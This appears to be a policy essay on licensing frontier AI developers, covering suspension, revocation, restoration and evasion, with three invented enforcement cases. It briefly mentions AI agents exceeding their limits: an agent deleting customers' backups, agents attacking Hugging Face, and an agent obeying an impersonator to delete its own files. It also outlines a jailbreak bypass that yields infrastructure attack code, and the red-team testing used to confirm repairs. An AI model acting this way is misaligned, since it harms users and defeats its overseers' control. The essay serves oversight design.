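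Having a lawyer may help. According to the paper's detailed counts, 16 of the 32 applicants with a lawyer succeeded, compared with 7 of the 44 without one. (The percentages in its summary don't match these counts.) But lawyers may prefer stronger cases, so these figures don't show how much they helped. AI developers will all have lawyers, so an authority should expect well-prepared applications from companies that have changed very little.

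American numbers are smaller. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* records 24 petitions for reinstatement over two financial years. The board granted six and denied eight in that time, though some of those decisions may concern petitions from earlier years.

### Whether they offend again

Hardly any studies have followed people who regained a licence after losing it. Milroy and colleagues came across one doctor who regained registration after a criminal conviction and later lost it again for dishonesty, but they did not track the 23 successful applicants afterwards. *Addressing Recidivism*, an editorial in a journal of medical regulation, calls data on repeat misconduct sparse.

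The available studies mostly concern doctors who received milder sanctions. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) covers 975 doctors and physician assistants whom Washington State disciplined between 2008 and 2020. The state disciplined 66 of them (6.8%) again during those years. This probably understates the long-term rate, because clinicians first disciplined near the end of the period had little time to reoffend. In Canada, about 6% of the psychiatrists disciplined from 2000 to 2009 were repeat offenders, and they accounted for 11% of the cases, according to *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada*.

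The most useful finding for AI regulation is that 48% of the later discipline in Washington followed a failure to comply with an earlier order. Many of these doctors had not repeated the original misconduct. The medical commission thinks most such failures are preventable. Since 2017, it has given each disciplined clinician a compliance officer who explains the order and checks in regularly. An AI authority that returns a licence under conditions should budget for the same support.

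Close supervision appears to help some doctors. In *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians*, 802 American doctors with drug or alcohol problems signed contracts with treatment and monitoring programmes. Five years later, 79% had an unrestricted licence and were working. Of those who completed their contracts, 95% still had a licence, compared with 21% of those who did not. The gap is partly due to differences between the doctors, since a severe relapse can end both the contract and the licence. A company has no exact equivalent of a blood test, although an inspector can check its security logs without warning.

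### Restoring an AI licence

After revocation, the burden of proof should move from the authority to the developer, as it does for doctors. The Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service, which hears cases about British paramedics, physiotherapists and other health workers, follows the same rule. Its *Practice notes* (2026) say that applicants present their case first and must prove, on the balance of probabilities, the facts they rely on.

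A suspended developer still has its licence, so the burden on it should be lighter. Once an approved independent laboratory confirms the repair the court asked for, the authority should have 14 days to lift the suspension or explain to the court why the repair is inadequate. Otherwise officials could prolong a suspension by never being satisfied.

One year seems a reasonable minimum wait before an AI company can reapply after revocation, with five years for the managers personally responsible. Five years would be far too long for the company, but with no wait it could reapply the next day, and revocation would differ little from suspension. Even a year without income would put most developers out of business, so the most likely applicant is a new owner that has bought what is left of the company and replaced the management.

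What counts as a repair depends on the fault. For a security failure, an outside team should try to break in and fail. For a dangerous model, the laboratory should test the exact version that will return to service, and run enough tests to detect a rare fault. Suppose the old model gave dangerous help in 2% of attempts and the authority will accept a rate of 0.1%:

attempts needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

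If the true rate were still 0.1%, that many attempts would have only a 5% chance of producing no dangerous answers. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but only for the method of attack the laboratory tried. The laboratory should also let skilled testers look for new methods.

Dishonesty is the hardest fault to test. British tribunals look for insight, but Milroy and colleagues cite the legal academic Paula Case, who argues that remorse in these hearings can be a "contrived exchange". HCPTS warns that an applicant who tries to reopen the original findings may still be in denial. This is hard on anyone whose licence was removed by mistake. HCPTS panels can therefore review a striking-off order at any time if relevant new evidence appears, and an AI statute should allow the same.

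The authority should rely more on records than on an apology, which a company can hire people to write. The developer could show who made the false statement, who knew about it, and how its new procedures would have prevented it. Better still, it could show a case where its safety staff reported bad news and managers acted on it.

British tribunals cannot attach conditions when they restore a doctor to the register, so doctors must return without restrictions or not at all. Panels of the Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service (HCPTS) can limit a returning health worker's practice, and must direct the applicant to complete 60 days of professional updating first. Conditional restoration suits AI licensing much better, because an authority that could only restore a full licence would probably refuse any doubtful application.

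A developer could return in stages, first running the model on isolated computers, then offering it to a few vetted customers, then to everyone, and only later starting another large training run. Each stage should have a minimum length and published tests for moving on. When the Commerce Department let Anthropic's models return in June 2026, it reserved the right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change", according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Wording that broad means a developer can't tell when its probation is over.

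If the developer breaks the conditions on which it got its licence back, the authority should consider going straight to court. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards consider revoking a doctor's licence for repeated lesser violations, especially after attempts to correct them. The court should still ask whether the breach was deliberate, because the Washington figures suggest that poor communication about an order can cause violations.

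### Ways round a revocation

The easiest way for a developer to avoid revocation is to give up the licence first. Among doctors in California, surrender is more common than revocation. The state's medical board revoked 38 licences in 2024–25, while 88 doctors surrendered theirs. Surrender spares everyone a hearing, but it could let a company avoid findings against its managers. In Britain, a doctor who voluntarily leaves the register while under investigation can return only through a full restoration process, according to the General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026). An AI statute should require the same of a developer that surrenders its licence after being charged, and let the authority finish its case against the people involved.

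Those people might then start another company. The Federal Aviation Administration's practice of recording who controlled a closed airline is one answer, and other fields have more:

- Bank regulators can ban a person from the whole industry. Knowingly defying the ban is a crime with a sentence of up to five years.
- The US health department can exclude a company from Medicare if an excluded person owns 5% or more of it. Giving the shares to a close relative does not necessarily help.
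- Federal trucking officials look for "reincarnated" companies by comparing their owners, managers, employees, vehicles and addresses with those of carriers in trouble. They can then combine the two safety records.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the individuals who operate reactors as well as the companies that own them, and can suspend an individual's licence, according to the U.S. Code.

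An AI authority could license a few people in each company, such as the heads of security and model testing. Their records would follow them to a new employer, and they would have a personal reason to refuse an improper order. But the executive who gave the order might have no licence to lose. The banking ban handles that case better because it can apply to directors and owners.

The authority should leave ordinary researchers out of any ban. Most will have had no part in the breach, the country needs their skills, and some would move to a competitor abroad if banned. The authority should therefore presume that a new company is a successor only if it shares the old one's controllers or uses its model weights. Hiring the old company's engineers would justify a closer inspection, but not that presumption.

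An AI statute should require the regulator's consent for a sale of model weights, and the buyer should need its own licence to run them. Section 184 of the US Atomic Energy Act has a similar consent rule for nuclear licences. A licence holder cannot transfer its licence without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent, even indirectly by selling control of the company. Anyone whose interests the transfer may affect can request a hearing.

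Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This has practical advantages, but a small firm could buy a powerful model cheaply in a bankruptcy sale and still be too small to need a licence. The law should therefore require a licence for anyone holding the weights of a model that once needed one.

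Some owners would sell their model weights before the case began. A failed bank's receiver can undo transfers that insiders or debtors made in the previous five years with intent to cheat the bank or its regulators. A receiver with the same power over an AI developer could recover the money from a sale of weights, but a court could not be sure of recovering every copy.

Relocation is harder to prevent. A developer might move its staff abroad, rent computers there and serve American customers over the internet. The authority could forbid American companies to buy or resell the service, but individuals would find ways to use it. To do more, the authority would need other governments' help. State medical boards often act on each other's decisions, and discipline by another authority was among the most common reasons for discipline in the Washington study. Governments have no comparable arrangement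 for AI, and a government that wants its own AI industry may welcome the company.

A developer about to lose its licence could also publish its weights, whether to keep its model in use or to spite the authority. It could not then recall the copies. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that it also could not decommission the systems that other people build from them. Congress should therefore write the freeze on publishing and moving weights into every licence, so that it applies automatically when the authority files charges. Inspectors should arrive at the developer's data centres before its managers read the charges.

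## Three invented cases worked from first notice to outcome

Tarnbrook is an invented American developer. Customers reach its best model, Tarn 5, through Tarnbrook's servers and three cloud companies, and the model earns Tarnbrook $12 million a day. The previous version, Tarn 4, is still in service. In 2027, before the invented licensing statute took effect, the company published the weights of a smaller model, Tarn 2. Every name, date and figure in the three cases is invented unless it comes from a named source.

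The cases are alternatives, so nothing Tarnbrook does in one counts against it in another. The same ten rules apply to all of them:

1. A company holds one licence that lists each model and activity separately, and the authority can act against a single entry.
2. The developer sends a short report within 72 hours of learning of a serious incident, and a full account within 30 days.
3. The authority gives written notice and 30 days to cure a breach, unless the breach was wilful or safety cannot wait.
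4. The authority can add licence conditions itself, and the developer can challenge them in court.
5. In an emergency, the authority can suspend an entry for up to 14 days on probable cause. Its chief technical officer and its head must both sign, and a judge reads the papers within a day.
6. Only a federal judge can order a longer suspension, on the balance of probabilities, or revoke the licence, on clear and convincing evidence.
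7. An order goes to everyone who runs the model, and critical users must keep a tested backup.
8. Once an approved laboratory confirms a repair, the authority has 14 days to lift the suspension, in stages if necessary, or explain its refusal to the court.
9. Charges seeking revocation freeze the sale, publication and movement of weights, and the trial starts within 60 days.
10. After revocation, an administrator serves critical users for up to 90 days and then puts the weights into custody. The company may reapply after one year, and the managers responsible after five.

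### Case one: late and incomplete reports

| Date in 2030 | What happens | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Tarnbrook learns that an agent running on Tarn 5 has deleted several customers' backup files | Nobody yet | Customers' complaints to Tarnbrook |
| 19 March | The short report arrives, 12 days late | Nobody yet | The authority's filing record |
| 21 March | Tarnbrook receives a notice with 30 days to cure | The authority's head of compliance | The filing record and the report |
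| 3 April | The full account arrives on time but omits the cause and the number of customers affected. The authority adds both gaps to the notice | The head of compliance | The account itself |
| 20 April | The cure period ends. Tarnbrook has explained the cause but still can't count the customers, because it kept no record | The head of compliance refers the case upwards | Tarnbrook's reply, which blames a reporting team of two |
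| 2 May | The authority adds two conditions for six months: an outside auditor checks the incident log every month, and a named executive signs each report | The authority's head | The whole file |
| 2 November | The conditions end | The authority's head | Six audits that found no late or missing report |

Tarnbrook gets a notice and then conditions on its licence, the two mildest responses, because nothing suggests that it was hiding the incident. A suspension would harm its customers far more than the late report did.

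A report on 19 March would have been on time under California's SB 53, which allows 15 days for most incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also allow 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A short deadline means the authority is warned while it can still act, but the developer may not yet know what went wrong, so the second rule requires two reports.

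Proving that a report is incomplete is also harder than it looks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a report under the Illinois law must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. Tarnbrook could have met those requirements in four sentences without mentioning the cause. The definition of an incident can leave a larger gap. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

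Fines as large as the state laws allow would add little, because Tarnbrook earns $1 million from Tarn 5 every two hours. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The process is most likely to go wrong at the end of the cure period. A late form has hurt nobody, the official handling it has more urgent work, and the company keeps asking for another two weeks, so it is easy to keep extending the deadline. A second extension with no written reason in the file is a sign that this is happening. If the authority publishes how many extensions it grants each quarter, outsiders can see the problem too.

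### Case two: safeguards that may not work

| Date in 2030 | What happens | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June, 9 a.m. | A university laboratory reports a way round Tarn 5's safeguards that seems to produce working attacks on water-treatment plants | The authority's duty officer opens a case | Transcripts of 12 attempts |
| 10 June, 2 p.m. | Government engineers repeat the bypass but can't yet tell whether the attack code would work on a real plant. The bypass fails on Tarn 4 and on two rivals' models | The chief technical officer certifies the results | 40 attempts on each model |
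| 10 June, 6 p.m. | Tarnbrook, which has had the evidence for three hours, replies that the code is useless | Nobody yet | Tarnbrook's written reply |
| 10 June, 8 p.m. | The authority suspends Tarn 5 until 24 June at the latest, and customers move to Tarn 4 | The chief technical officer and the head | The tests, the reply and the comparison below |
| 11 June | The order stands | A federal judge | The authority's papers |
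| 18 June | After a hearing, the suspension continues until Tarnbrook repairs the safeguards | The judge | A joint test on a replica of a plant's controls, in which 3 of 10 attacks worked |
| 9 July | The repaired version produces no working attack in 2,995 attempts | An approved laboratory | Its test records |
| 11 July | Tarn 5 returns to 100 vetted customers | The authority | The laboratory's report |
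| 25 July | Tarn 5 returns to everyone | The authority | Two weeks of usage records with no successful bypass |

At 8 p.m. on 10 June the officials know that the bypass exists but not whether it gives an attacker any real help. They can compare the expected harm of waiting with the cost of acting:

suspend if p × h > c

Here p is the chance that the allegation is true, h is the daily expected harm if it is true, and c is the daily cost of the suspension to the developer and its customers. The officials put p at 0.2 and h at $60 million, so the expected harm from waiting is $12 million a day.

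| | Daily cost to Tarnbrook | Daily cost to customers | c | p × h | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $12 million | $8 million | $20 million | $12 million | No |
| Customers move to Tarn 4 | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million | $12 million | Yes |

The evidence is the same in both rows. The older model makes the suspension worthwhile because customers can switch to it, so a mistaken suspension does less harm. Fable's customers had a similar fallback in June 2026 because the order did not affect Claude Opus 4.8 (Mishcon de Reya, 2026). A fallback helps only if the same bypass fails on it, so the engineers tested Tarn 4 before anyone signed the order.

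Officials would have to estimate h from how much the bypass unlocks. Anthropic distinguishes a bypass that unlocks one harmful task from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them, and said in June that nobody had yet found a universal bypass for Fable. If the Tarn 5 bypass were universal and h were $600 million, even a 2% chance would justify suspension with the fallback in place.

The comparison doesn't settle whether the order is lawful, because the authority also needs probable cause, which the Supreme Court has declined to express as a percentage. One judge might accept a 20% chance because the engineers had repeated the bypass themselves and doubted only its usefulness. Another might think that too weak a reason to switch off a company's main product. Congress could avoid this disagreement by specifying in law that a smaller chance is enough when the possible harm is large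 and customers have a fallback.

#### What a faster hearing saves

On these figures, the order is a mistake four times out of five. With the fallback, a mistaken order costs $64 million if the hearing corrects it after 8 days and $480 million if the correction takes 60. A dangerous model stays off in either case until somebody repairs it, so the faster hearing saves money only when the order was wrong:

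average saving = 0.8 × ($480 million − $64 million) ≈ $333 million

A hurried judge may also clear a dangerous model. Suppose that happened in one dangerous case in ten, and nobody noticed for the remaining 52 days. Each of those days would cost $52 million, which is the $60 million of harm minus the $8 million saved by ending the suspension:

average cost of hurrying = 0.2 × 0.1 × 52 × $52 million ≈ $54 million

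The early hearing is still a much better choice. It would stop being better only if the judge wrongly cleared more than about 60% of dangerous models, which is a higher error rate than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

The rule stops working when h has no upper limit. An official who fears that a model could help somebody start a pandemic might put h at $10 trillion a day. A one-in-a-million chance then gives an expected harm of $10 million a day, which is enough to suspend Tarn 5. Nobody could prove that a frontier model poses a smaller chance than that, so the rule would justify suspending all of them for ever. The authority should therefore have to show specifically how the harm could happen, with evidence that this model makes it more likely than other available models do. It could still act against an extreme danger, but not on the basis of a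 high h alone.

The rule also fails when nobody can estimate p. The first report of a new kind of bypass has no track record, and honest experts might put the chance anywhere from 2% to 40%. The expected harm would then lie between $1.2 million and $24 million a day, a range that could support either decision. Officials can instead work out how high the chance would have to be, which is c divided by h, or about 13% with the fallback and 33% without it. Judging whether the evidence puts the chance above that threshold is easier than estimating the chance itself. If they can't judge even that, they should take a cheap, reversible step, such as disabling Tarn 5's cybersecurity functions for a day while the engineers build the replica plant.

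*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI policy as a whole. Responding too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm. It calls for laws such as SB 53 to produce more evidence for later decisions. For an authority with a single evening to decide, evidence from earlier incidents would help mainly by narrowing the range for p.

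#### Reaching every copy, and bringing the model back

Delivery of the order is the step most likely to go wrong, because the order may miss a version of the model. After the June 2026 order, Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic seemed to be deciding for itself who kept the preview, and the European cybersecurity agency lost the access it had expected. That may have been lawful, but if a preview of Tarn 5 had the same weak safeguards, leaving the preview running would defeat the purpose of the suspension.

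The gap would show if a test request through one of the cloud companies still got an answer, or if use of a related version jumped the day after the order. A jump would need careful interpretation, because some of it may come from software that nobody has switched off. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that customers build models into internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests automatically.

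The cloud companies must also check that the order is genuine. Perez describes an AI agent that shut down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative privileges because a stranger who had copied the owner's display name told it to. A forged order against Tarn 5 could cost $20 million a day, so each company should confirm any order with the authority through a channel agreed in advance.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Secretary Howard Lutnick himself determined that the safeguards were adequate when Commerce let Mythos return. In Tarnbrook's case, an outside laboratory supplies the evidence for the return, so the officials who ordered the suspension are not the only ones judging whether to end it.

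### Case three: repeated concealment

| Date | What happens | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2030 | An employee reports that managers removed two failed security tests from a safety report | The authority opens an investigation | Emails and the original test log |
| 16 January | The authority demands Tarnbrook's records by subpoena | The authority's head | The employee's documents |
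| 11 February | New releases and large training runs stop, and an outside auditor starts work | A federal judge | Tarnbrook's own records, which confirm the report |
| 3 June | The suspension ends, but the auditor stays | The authority | Tarnbrook has passed both tests and dismissed a manager |
| 9 September | The auditor reports that in July an intruder reached a server holding Tarn 5's weights, and that staff kept this out of the incident log | The authority's head prepares charges | A cloud company's access records |
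| 12 September | Inspectors enter the data centres. The authority then files charges seeking revocation, which freezes the weights | The authority's head | Both sets of records |
| 4 November | The trial begins | The judge | Testimony from the employee, the auditor and the managers |
| 22 November | The licence ends, and an administrator takes over the servers | The judge | Clear and convincing evidence that senior managers ordered both concealments |
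| 22 December | Ordinary customers have left | The administrator | Usage records |
| 20 February 2031 | The last hospital switches to another model, and the weights go into custody | The administrator | The hospital's test results and the register of copies |

The first concealment leads to a suspension because Tarnbrook might still have been able to correct it by replacing one manager. The second happened while an auditor was in the building and involved more senior managers. Any further condition or suspension would depend on reports from those same managers, so the judge has few options short of revocation.

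Tarn 5 stays in service until the trial, although an intruder may have copied it. Switching it off would not recover a stolen copy, and nobody has found a fault in the model itself. But on 12 September the authority puts an outside team in charge of the servers' security as a licence condition.

Discovery is the step most likely to go wrong, since the case begins only because an employee came forward. Several laws would make the lie illegal but wouldn't help anyone discover it. California, for example, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. Illinois will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit, according to KPMG. Audits are more useful for discovery, but auditors who came each December would have found the July intrusion five months late.

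Investigators can also demand records instead of relying on what a company chooses to report. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But that attack was already widely known, and a subpoena is much less useful when nobody knows there is anything to ask for.

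The clearest sign of concealment is a mismatch between the developer's incident log and a cloud company's records. Silence can be another. Suppose developers of Tarnbrook's size report six incidents a year on average, and that incidents happen independently of each other:

chance of no incidents in six months = e⁻³ ≈ 5%

chance of no incidents in a year = e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.25%

A year without an incident report should prompt an inspection, though it wouldn't prove that the company was hiding incidents, because an unusually careful company would also have fewer of them. Outsiders could help spot such gaps if they could read the reports. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, freedom of information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies submit. This would protect trade secrets, but only officials could compare the reports. The authority could at least publish the number of reports from each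 developer.

#### The copies of Tarn 2

The judge's order does not affect copies of Tarn 2 that people have already downloaded. Suppose people have downloaded it 300,000 times since 2027. Some users will have altered the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. It adds that such models often pass between many people and across several countries, which makes their spread hard to track.

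Revocation may leave these users worse off in one respect, because Tarnbrook's engineers will no longer repair faults in Tarn 2. Even a good repair might not reach everyone, since the developer of an open-weight model can't make users install an update. The safety tests that Tarnbrook published with the model are also now suspect. The administrator should pay an independent laboratory to repeat them and should publish the results, with a warning if they differ from Tarnbrook's.

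If the new tests show that Tarn 2 is dangerous, the authority can ask the main download sites to remove it. Removal is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Determined ones will still find copies, so the authority should also warn the likely victims. If Tarn 2 is good at finding flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals can run it on their own systems and fix the flaws it finds.
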